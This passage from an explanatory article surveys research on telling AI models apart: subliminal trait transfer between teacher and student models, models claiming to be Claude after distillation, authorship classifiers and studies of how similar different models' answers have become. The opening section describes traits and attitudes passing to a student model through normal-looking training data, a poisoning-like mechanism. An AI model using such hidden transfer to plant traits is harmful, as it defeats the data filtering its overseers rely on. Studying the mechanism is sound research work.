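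This effect has a different cause. The paper's abstract, which Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* quotes, reports that the effect did not appear when teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that it must occur in any neural network under certain conditions. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Teacher and student start from the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. With a squared-error loss, one small step of training on the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

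Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst makes no progress in that direction, whatever the input is about. This is guaranteed only if the two models start from the same parameters, because otherwise the difference between their outputs is not JΔ.

Zhong's students learned from other companies' models, which had different parameters, so this argument does not apply to them. The students' response also depended on their pretraining data, which plays no part in the proof. Still, Zhong's results and the owl experiment both show that removing a word from the training data does not remove everything associated with it.

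Other effects fall between the two. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how a favourable view of Catholicism, New York City or Stalin passed from one model family to another through normal-looking text. Tang and Yen's student models also picked up an attitude to risk from a teacher model of another family. It makes sense that text can carry a trait further than strings of numbers can, because ordinary sentences have associations that most language models learn, and strings of numbers have few.

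### A new name without new behaviour

A student model can call itself Claude without having taken on much else from Claude. Zhong tested this with Qwen3.5-397B, which claimed to be Claude in 0.6% of its answers as released, 4.0% after training on human answers and 40.3% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. Zhong then asked the Claude-trained version 20 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, five times each. It still took the Chinese government's position much more often than Sonnet 4 did. When asked about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China all five times, while Sonnet 4 hedged all five times. This is probably because the everyday prompts used in training gave the student almost no examples of how Claude handles such subjects.

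*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested how models changed when the system prompt told them they were Claude. Qwen3-235B gave no uncensored answers on sensitive Chinese subjects under any name. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave them 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time when told it was Claude. It also wrote more like Claude, or like a caricature of it. "I appreciate" appeared in 61% of its answers, compared with 11% without the prompt and 1% for the real Claude Sonnet 4.6.

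Kimi K3 had claimed to be Claude unprompted, but when told to use that name, it accepted it in only five of ten runs, and its style barely changed. Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88% of its honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you". K3 did so in 11%, whether or not the prompt called it Claude. A model's name for itself, its writing style and its positions can therefore change independently.

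### How much a model's answer proves

A claim to be Claude is evidence of training on Claude's answers only if such training makes the claim more likely. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(claims to be Claude | trained on Claude's answers) / P(claims to be Claude | not trained on them).

Zhong's figures give rough values for this ratio. For OLMo-3-32B it is 52.8 / 2.8, or about 19, which would be fairly strong evidence. It is about 10 for Qwen3.5-397B and must be close to 1 for the Nemotron models. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the ratio for OLMo-3-32B is only 70.5 / 45.5, or about 1.5, because OLMo often calls itself GPT anyway. A model's claim to be ChatGPT is therefore very weak evidence about its teacher, though a claim to be Claude may be stronger evidence.

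In a real dispute, the ratio for Claude would probably be lower than 19, because the alternative to distillation is seldom training on human answers alone. The model may have been trained on a recent web corpus full of Claude's conversations, or on the outputs of a third model that had itself learned from Claude. Either would make it more likely to call itself Claude, even if the company under suspicion had not distilled Claude. As more of Claude's text reaches the web, models will also call themselves Claude by default more often, as they already do with ChatGPT.

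Greenblatt got K3 to produce dated identifiers of Claude models, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". K3 is unlikely to have learned these from Claude's descriptions of itself, because the real Claude models never identify themselves this way. Programmers write these identifiers in code that calls Anthropic's API, so public code is a possible source, as are records of API traffic.

A correct name proves even less. FastChat's fixed dialogues taught Vicuna to deny any connection with OpenAI, and K3 stopped calling itself Claude within three days. ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no wrong names in Lee and colleagues' test, which fits the reported ban on distillation, but one of the company's Seed models named both OpenAI and Anthropic as its developer in *Just Ask*. Either the ban had gaps or the names came from ordinary web text, and the model's answers are not enough to tell which.

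The case that K3 learned from Claude now rests mainly on other evidence. In July 2026, researchers objected that nobody had shown any proof of distillation (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Since then, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), US agencies have stated that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic has reported a campaign by Moonshot between May and July. The paper's three authorship detectors attributed almost all the writing of K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. K3's sparing use of Sonnet 4.6's honesty phrases seems to conflict with this, but those phrases were a few markers chosen by hand for one kind of scenario, and Fable 5 may not share them.

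Very short answers can identify a model more reliably than what it says it is. *Forty Questions* (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as naming a colour or a fruit. Forty of these answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time.

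## Can a classifier still tell the models apart?

A classifier can often tell which of a few known models wrote a single ordinary answer. The standard evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, in the same study as their fine-tuning experiments. They collected answers from five 2024 chat systems: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All five answered the same UltraChat prompts, so the topic of an answer gave no clue to its source. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each system and tested it on another 1,000 from each.

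The classifier combines LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn text into a list of numbers, with an added layer that picks one of the five sources. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. When there were only two systems to choose from, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT versus DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini versus DeepSeek. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, also found that answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were harder to classify than other models' answers.

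The result holds for more than one set of prompts. In a parallel test with four small open assistants (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), a classifier trained on answers to UltraChat prompts was still right about 90% of the time on prompts from real users. Closely related sources were much harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, against 25% by chance, and 37.9% for five temperature settings of the same Llama model, against 20% by chance.

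### Where the signal lies

Sun and colleagues then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They did the same with the base models behind the four small assistants.

| What the classifier saw | Five chat systems | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
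| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Layout marks only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Shuffling the words leaves only word choice to go on, yet accuracy stayed close to 89%. Even a simple linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of words, reached 85.5%. Its largest weights for ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", which was already a mark of ChatGPT's closing paragraphs in 2023. For Claude they included "here", "according to" and "based on". ChatGPT often opened with "Certainly!" or "Below is", while Claude tended to refer back to the user's material, as in "According to the text". Openings differed so much that the first token alone gave an accuracy of about 50%. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of"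 less often than the other four models.

For the layout test, the researchers replaced every word with a placeholder and kept only the marks for headings, lists, bold, italics and code. ChatGPT often put the key point of each list item in bold and added headings, while Claude mostly used plain lists. Layout was not essential, though, because the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the prompt asked the four small assistants for plain text.

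The rewriting tests, in which GPT-4o mini paraphrased, translated or summarised every answer, are harder to interpret. A Chinese translation contains almost none of the original English words, so the classifier's 91.8% accuracy on translations must depend on something else. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact wording. But a translation also preserves the order of the points, the number of paragraphs and the relative length, so "meaning" here includes how a model organises an answer and how much detail it gives. A one-paragraph summary removes most of that structure and detail, and accuracy on summaries fell to 58.1%.

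A classifier could also tell base models apart, though less accurately than the assistants made from them (87.3% against 96.3%). The comparison is rough because the base models continued web pages while the assistants answered UltraChat prompts.

How much of a model's style shows also depends on the task, because its habits appear mainly in the choices that the prompt leaves open. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a linear classifier on answers from eight model families to several hundred prompts. It was right 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. It was still right 55.9% of the time after the answers were fully paraphrased and stripped of openings, endings, layout, capitals and punctuation. In a separate test on an unfamiliar set of prompts, accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice and 87.8% for creative writing, but only 35.9%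 when the models had to rewrite a given text and 39.4% when they had to combine given sources. *Beyond Via* (2026) similarly reports about 60% accuracy in telling apart four models that had only polished existing abstracts.

### Newer models

All five chat systems in the original study now have successors. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried the same method on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Mistral and Llama families. The models wrote news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews of 90 to 220 words, without lists or other formatting. The method identified the right family 99.56% of the time. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a trained classifier had a perfect score on political analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

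A trained classifier soon goes out of date, however. When Ko and colleagues tested it on later versions from the same five families, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, accuracy dropped to 71.98%. It dropped to 65.27% when the type of text was new as well. Their own method, ATLAS, held up better, at 84.30% and 74.27%. It adapts a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to predict the text of each family, then checks which copy predicts an unknown text best. In simplified form, family k's score for a token is

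rₖ = Π min(pₖ / pⱼ, 1),

where pₖ is the probability that family k's copy gives to the token, and the product runs over all the other families j. The score is 1 if no other copy gave the token a higher probability, and it can never exceed 1, so a few very unusual tokens cannot outweigh the rest of the text. ATLAS averages these scores over the text and picks the family with the highest average.

The tell-tale phrases have changed too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected the reasons strong language models gave for attributing a text to a developer. According to these explanations, GPT now hedges its claims, often uses aphorisms and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude treats opposing views charitably, ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini uses many adjectives and stock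 phrases, and invents named sources in its news articles. A language model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer, but anyone can check the punctuation habits in the texts.

### When the true source is missing

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues seems to support the idea that all assistants descend from ChatGPT. They added a sixth model, Phi-4, an open model that Microsoft had trained on a substantial amount of synthetic text. They then trained a classifier on five of the models and had it attribute each of the sixth's answers to one of those five. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also attributed most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when each of them was left out.

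But when ChatGPT was left out, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and Microsoft released Phi-4 that December, so GPT-4o cannot have learned from Phi-4. The classifier also attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4 when DeepSeek was left out, and most of Phi-4's answers to ChatGPT or DeepSeek when Phi-4 was left out. The test finds which of the remaining models is most similar, but it doesn't show which model learned from the other.

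If a classifier attributes a left-out model's text to ChatGPT, the models don't necessarily have a common origin. Each style could be a point on a map, with ChatGPT in the middle and Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok one unit away to the north, east, south and west. The outer four would be 1.4 or 2 units from each other, so whichever one was left out, a classifier that had to choose the nearest remaining model would choose ChatGPT. The map would look like this if all four had learned from ChatGPT and then developed in different directions, but also if ChatGPT simply had the most average style of the five.

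Only evidence from outside the text can distinguish these two histories. For Grok, Desai and colleagues cite Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The classifier gave the same result for Claude and Gemini, but the researchers cite no such admission for either model.

The default can shift, and in the more recent data most of ATLAS's mistakes on newer versions went to Claude, including 32.5% of the newer Gemini texts and 13.7% of the newer GPT texts. This is probably because, of the five models ATLAS had learned, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most like the newer versions. That explanation is simpler than treating a wrong attribution as a sign of descent, which would require both Google and OpenAI to have trained on Claude's answers.

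### Classifiers that can abstain

A classifier that can leave a text unlabeled avoids part of this problem. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three different classifiers on texts by Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and accepted a label only if all three agreed. The classifiers disagreed on 1.06% of 200,000 test texts from these families, and the labels they agreed on were almost always right.

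The researchers then tried models that the classifiers had not seen. The three classifiers reached no agreement on 99.3% of Phi-4's texts and on all of Grok-1's. But they all named OpenAI for 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts. Tech.co's *Study: DeepSeek Could Be Training on OpenAI's Output* presented this result as support for the suspicion that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI.

All three researchers work for Copyleaks, which sells plagiarism-detection tools to businesses and schools (Axios, *New report*, 2024) and so has a commercial interest in showing that text can be traced to its source. On its website, the company advertises the finding as a "74.2% Stylistic Overlap" (Copyleaks, *Empowering Originality*). The figure is the share of R1's texts that the classifiers assigned to OpenAI when the only other options were Claude, Gemini, Llama or no verdict, but the label makes it sound as if three quarters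 of R1's style were OpenAI's.

The result is still stronger evidence than a forced choice would give, because the classifiers abstained on other models. But neither Phi-4 nor Grok-1 is a good control. Microsoft's technical report describes GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher, so the classifiers apparently missed a real connection. xAI published Grok-1 as a base model, which would not be expected to write like any assistant. A better control would be a finished assistant whose developer had never used OpenAI's outputs.

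Ko and colleagues came closer to a proper test by training ATLAS only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then applying it to six student models whose teachers were known. They counted a text as rejected if none of the three adapted copies predicted it better than the original Qwen model. The table gives the most similar family for each model and the share of its texts assigned to that family, with rejected texts included.

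| Model | Most similar family | Share of texts | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six students with known teachers | the teacher's, in all six cases | 63.3–93.6% | 0.6–30.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | GPT | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT | 41.5% | 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | Claude | 93.8% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | GPT | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude | 85.2% | 0.1% |
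| GLM-5.2 | Claude | 84.7% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3 7B, no reported distillation from the three | GPT | 40.6% | 68.2% |
| Granite 3.0 8B, no reported distillation from the three | Gemini | 43.7% | 74.6% |

ATLAS found the right teacher every time, even for two students of GPT with different base models. The rejection rates are less convincing because Falcon3 and Granite 3.0 are small models from 2024, while the others are recent. A copy of Qwen trained on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 might predict any recent assistant's outputs better than an unadapted Qwen does, even if that assistant had learned from neither model. The test lacks a control in the form of a current assistant known not to have learned from any of the three families. ByteDance's models might qualify if the company's reported ban on distillation held.

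Kimi K2.6 shows how much a classifier's answer depends on the list of candidates. ATLAS could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, and mostly chose Claude. Claude Fable 5.2, which could name any developer, correctly named Moonshot for 77% of K2.6's texts in Desai and colleagues' study.

Desai and colleagues also compared the models' writing statistically and checked whether the similarities were just part of a dense style that recent models share. After they removed that style from the comparison, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to Claude, and recent Qwen and MiniMax models were closest to GPT. This comparison is better evidence of a specific connection than a forced choice is because, like SCOUT's adjustment, it discounts what the candidates have in common.

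### Distinct models in a shared register

An accuracy of 97% is compatible with the claim that AI models all write alike. Accuracy depends on how much two models differ compared with the variation within each, so a small difference can be enough.

Suppose that one number measures the style of an answer, and that two models' answers form bell curves of equal width along this scale. Let d be the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The best rule divides the scale halfway between them, so it makes a mistake only when an answer lies more than d/2 from its own centre in the direction of the other. Its accuracy is therefore

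Φ(d/2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. Since Φ(1.9) is about 0.97, an accuracy of 97% requires centres only about 3.8 standard deviations apart. For 99.9%, the highest figure for any pair of chat systems, the distance is 6.2.

This formula does not include human writing. If the centre of human writing were 40 standard deviations from both models, the models would be more than ten times as far from it as from each other, and a classifier would still tell them apart with 97% accuracy. The accuracy would be the same if human writing lay halfway between them. We therefore can't tell from the classifier's accuracy whether the models share a register.

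The distance of 3.8 can also consist of many tiny differences. If a classifier combines n independent features, and the two models differ by δ standard deviations on each, the total distance is d = δ√n. With 200 features, a δ of 0.27 is enough to reach 3.8. Each feature alone would identify the right model only 55% of the time, so a reader might notice none of them and conclude that the two models write identically. Real features of text are neither independent nor exactly normally distributed, but the words that separated ChatGPT from Claude include very ordinary ones.

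Linguists call one person's consistent way of using language an idiolect, and *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) applies the term to individual models. It argues against treating AI text as a single language, but models can have their own idiolects and still share a register, as lawyers do when they write legal prose.

Showing that the register exists requires comparing the models' writing with people's. Ko and colleagues did this with the method whose accuracy at identifying a model's family had fallen to 72% on newer versions. They trained it to separate AI text from human text and set it to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. It caught 99.97% of the newer models' texts, and 95.79% when the types of text were also new. The newer models had thus moved away from their predecessors' styles, but their texts were no harder to distinguish from human writing. If each family differed from human writing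 only in its own way, a classifier that had become worse at identifying the families should also have missed more of their texts.

Part of this may come from how the texts were made. The human texts came from existing collections, such as news articles and Amazon reviews, while the models had only a headline or a product name and had to invent the details. A classifier could have learned to spot invented details as well as style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found a limited set of features that carry over from one model to another and a larger set that depend on the model. Lexical diversity, or how varied a text's vocabulary is, was the most informative feature for separating Gemini 3 Flash from human writers and the fourth most informative for GPT-5.4-mini, which stood out more for its readability scores and its proportions of vowels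 and consonants.

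## How similar the models' answers are, and how that changed from 2023 to 2026

Researchers also measure the similarity of models' answers directly, because a classifier's accuracy does not show how similar the answers are. Most have used embedding similarity, which compares texts mainly by subject and meaning. By this measure, models from different companies give similar answers, and the answers have become more similar over time. Results for layout, vocabulary and other features are more mixed.

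### How embedding similarity works

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Developers train it so that the arrows of texts with related meanings point in similar directions. As with SCOUT's counts, the comparison uses the cosine of an angle, here the one between two texts' arrows x and y:

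cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|).

Two arrows have a similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Distance is one minus similarity, here 0.04. The average distance between answers to the same prompt is called the intra-model distance if one model wrote them, and the inter-model distance if two different models did.

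A similarity of 0.8 may be high under one embedding model and ordinary under another, because each spreads texts out differently. Interpreting a score therefore requires comparing it with the scores of other pairs of texts under the same embedding model. Much of the dispute over whether AI models have converged is about which pairs to use for that comparison.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that different models give similar answers. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 models, such as for a motto or a product description. They chose 100 of these and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The models sampled each token from the most likely options, which together made up 90% of the probability, so their answers could vary.

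Even so, each model's answers to the same prompt were often very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, and 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. For comparison, answers that Jiang and colleagues paired at random from the whole collection had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

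Some answers overlapped word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though that is less surprising for two models from one company.

The paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions. They saw two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

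The 50 most similar answers to each prompt, out of 1,250, came from about eight different models on average. If each model's answers had closely resembled only one another, all 50 would have come from a single model.

Jiang and colleagues did not establish why the models were so similar, but they suggested shared data or contamination by AI-written text as possible reasons. They also warned that developers who distill from several teachers to get variety may get less than they expect.

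### A harder comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that random pairs make the comparison too easy because the two answers usually respond to different prompts. One might introduce an invented religion while the other discusses what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two writers who stay on topic will give more similar answers than these when asked the same question.

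Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a better comparison uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They looked for such pairs in two ways, using answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and sort them by core idea.

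| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, same model, whatever the idea | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

The last row gives Jiang and colleagues' results for min-p, a sampling method meant to make answers more varied. Pairs with different ideas often have a similarity above 0.8, so passing that threshold does not show that two answers have the same idea. But 61.2% of the pairs in the last row pass it, which is 1.9 times the rate for different-idea pairs by one method (32%) and 3.1 times the rate by the other (20%). Schaeffer and colleagues therefore accept that some convergence is real, though less than the original comparison suggested.

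That surviving effect comes from one model's answers to the same prompt, so it mainly shows that models repeat themselves. The evidence that different models give similar answers is weaker. The lowest average similarity between two models is 0.71, about the same as the median for pairs of answers with different ideas, and only the closest pairs of models, at around 0.8, are clearly above that median.

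Embedding similarity is also a weak measure of style by itself. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different prompts, the average similarity was 0.111 when the same model wrote both answers and 0.109 when different models did. A model's writing habits hardly affect this measure unless the answers share a topic.

### Rivers and weavers

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time-metaphor experiment with 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to, instead of judging clusters on a flattened map. An answer could contain several comparisons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

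| Time compared to | 15 newer models, 750 answers | Jiang and colleagues' 43 models, 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|
| a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| a thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| a weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The models' 750 answers contain one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than the two main clusters described. This correction hardly makes the models look more original. Since 80.5% of the answers mention a river, the chance that two picked at random both mention one is 0.805², or 65%.

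Time was an unusually favourable example for the Hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven other topics, including love, food and the internet, and answers about time varied least by their measures of variety within each model. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models' answers may reflect what people write. Jiang and colleagues had not collected human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

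The 50 most similar answers came from eight models. If the answers contained no trace of which model wrote them, those 50 would be like a random sample of the 1,250 and would include about 22 of the 25 models, because each model would have roughly a 12% chance of being left out. Eight is closer to 1 than to 22, but here too, nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers.

Some of the repetition disappears when the prompt asks for something unusual. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The repetition is partly a default, and users mostly see it because they rarely ask for anything else.

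Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. They acknowledge in their paper that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify the answers, and that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation.

### Human answers as a baseline

A later study, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), compared models' answers with a human baseline. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, most with at least three human replies, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open models. This comparison is fairer than one with news articles or product reviews because OpenAssistant's volunteers were answering the same requests as the models.

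| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The average distance was 0.250 between two models and 0.343 between two people, so models were about 73% as far apart as people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more similar than the average pair of people. The other eight all included one of two very small models, whose text in languages other than English was often incoherent. In 12 of the 13 languages, the models were more similar to each other than people were. The exception was Basque, where incoherent text from the smallest models also lowered the similarity.

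This is the best evidence that different models answer more alike than different people do. But the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585, and longer answers have room to cover all the obvious points, which could make them similar. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, one model's repeated answers were still more alike than human answers, by almost the same margin. They did not report this check for answers from different models, so length could still explain part of why those are more alike than human answers.

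### Shrinking distances since 2023

The studies so far compare models at one point in time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested how the similarity of models' answers has changed, using 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave the models the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer.

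For models i and j and prompts numbered 1 to P, they calculated the average distance

d̄ᵢⱼ = (1/P) Σ [1 − cos(xᵢₚ, xⱼₚ)],

where xᵢₚ is the embedding of model i's answer to prompt p. They sorted the models by release date into nine successive periods and compared only models from different developers within the same period. A straight line fitted to these distances then gave the average change from one period to the next.

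| Prompts | Distance in the first period | Distance in the last period | Change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses of objects | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
| 100 open-ended requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

Over the eight steps from the first period to the last, the fitted lines fall by 0.11 for the object task, or about 22%, but by only 0.013 for the ordinary requests, or about 4%. To check that no single model was responsible, Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each developer, and the distance fell every time.

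The direction of the trend is thus fairly certain for these prompts, but its size is less certain. The few models from the earliest periods have the most influence on the slope. The object task has only ten prompts, and each model answered each prompt once. Patel and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effects of distillation, shared training data and common training methods.

*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that newer models were closer to models from other families than older models were. Its sample goes back to GPT-2, a base model that differed sharply from the rest, so part of the trend may only reflect the change from base models to assistants.

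### Comparing features separately

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures of similarity, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and presentation, because a single score cannot show whether two models share their ideas, their grammar or their layout. They first checked which measures match what readers notice by having eight people rate 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. The raters judged the overall similarity of each pair and, a day later, its similarity in meaning and in form.

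Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of meaning but at only 0.140 with those of form, which was not statistically significant. A measure that matched the two answers sentence by sentence correlated more strongly with the ratings of meaning, at 0.606. The best predictor of the ratings of form was whether both answers used a list or neither did, at 0.590.

In one pair, both answers explained what a linear graph is. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but readers rated them 2 out of 5 for overall similarity and 1 out of 5 for form. One answer was a long article with headings, while the other was a short explanation whose definition contradicted its example.

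For the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues had 18 models answer 279 open-ended prompts and kept at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. They removed style instructions from the prompts, since a request for bullet points would have made the layouts alike. Fifteen were open models from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite families, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The other three were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, all low-cost models. The comparison did not include Claude or any of the largest commercial models.

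The 25 measures have different units, so Qiu and colleagues put them on a common scale with the score

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

D_intra is the average distance between two answers by the same model to the same prompt, and D_inter is the average distance between answers by two different models to the same prompt. D_random is the distance between two answers picked at random from all models and prompts. N is 1 when answers from different models are as close to each other as two answers from the same model, and 0 when they are no closer than randomly picked answers.

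For embeddings, the distances are 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs:

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.906.

The paper gives 0.905, calculated from unrounded distances. This was the highest score of all 25 measures.

One of the lowest scores was for openings. Here another language model decided whether each answer began with a stock phrase such as "Certainly!" or "That's a great question". The distance is the share of pairs in which one answer has such an opening and the other does not, which was 6.8% within a model, 32.4% between models and 35.7% for random pairs:

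N = (0.357 − 0.324) / (0.357 − 0.068) = 0.033 / 0.289 ≈ 0.114,

or 0.115 without rounding. If a model uses such an opening in a share p of its answers, two of its answers will differ in 2p(1 − p) of cases. A figure of 6.8% corresponds to a p of about 3.5% or 96.5%, so a typical model opens this way either almost always or almost never. The measure does not distinguish one stock phrase from another, so a model that writes "Sure!" counts as identical to one that writes "Certainly!".

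| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Mix of emotions expressed | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.797 |
| Proportions of parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| Whether there is a list | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
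| Whether there is bold or italic text | 0.073 | 0.235 | 0.327 | 0.364 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Lexical diversity | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | 0.332 |
| Whether there are headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing, such as an offer of more help | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues write that the models said "similar things in different words". The models made similar points with similar grammar and a similar emotional tone, but differed in wording, range of vocabulary, headings, and how they greeted the user and signed off. On average, two models' answers to the same prompt differed in length by about 1,500 characters, three times the difference between two answers from one model.

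The embedding score of 0.905 overstates the similarity, however, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave. The random pairs mostly answer different prompts, which makes D_random very large and pushes N towards 1. The raw distances show less similarity. Answers from different models are 1.7 times as far apart as answers from the same model, and their openings are 4.8 times as far apart.

N is best read as a measure of whether the prompt or the model determines a feature. Embeddings score high because an answer's topic depends on the prompt, while openings score low because whether an answer starts with "Certainly!" depends mostly on the model. A habit that every model has on every prompt would make all three distances small, and N could not detect it. Neither N nor a classifier's accuracy can therefore show whether the models share a register without a comparison with human writing, which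 this study does not include.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models, with one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The models became more consistent with themselves. The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those. The distance between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 measures, but rose on 14 of those.

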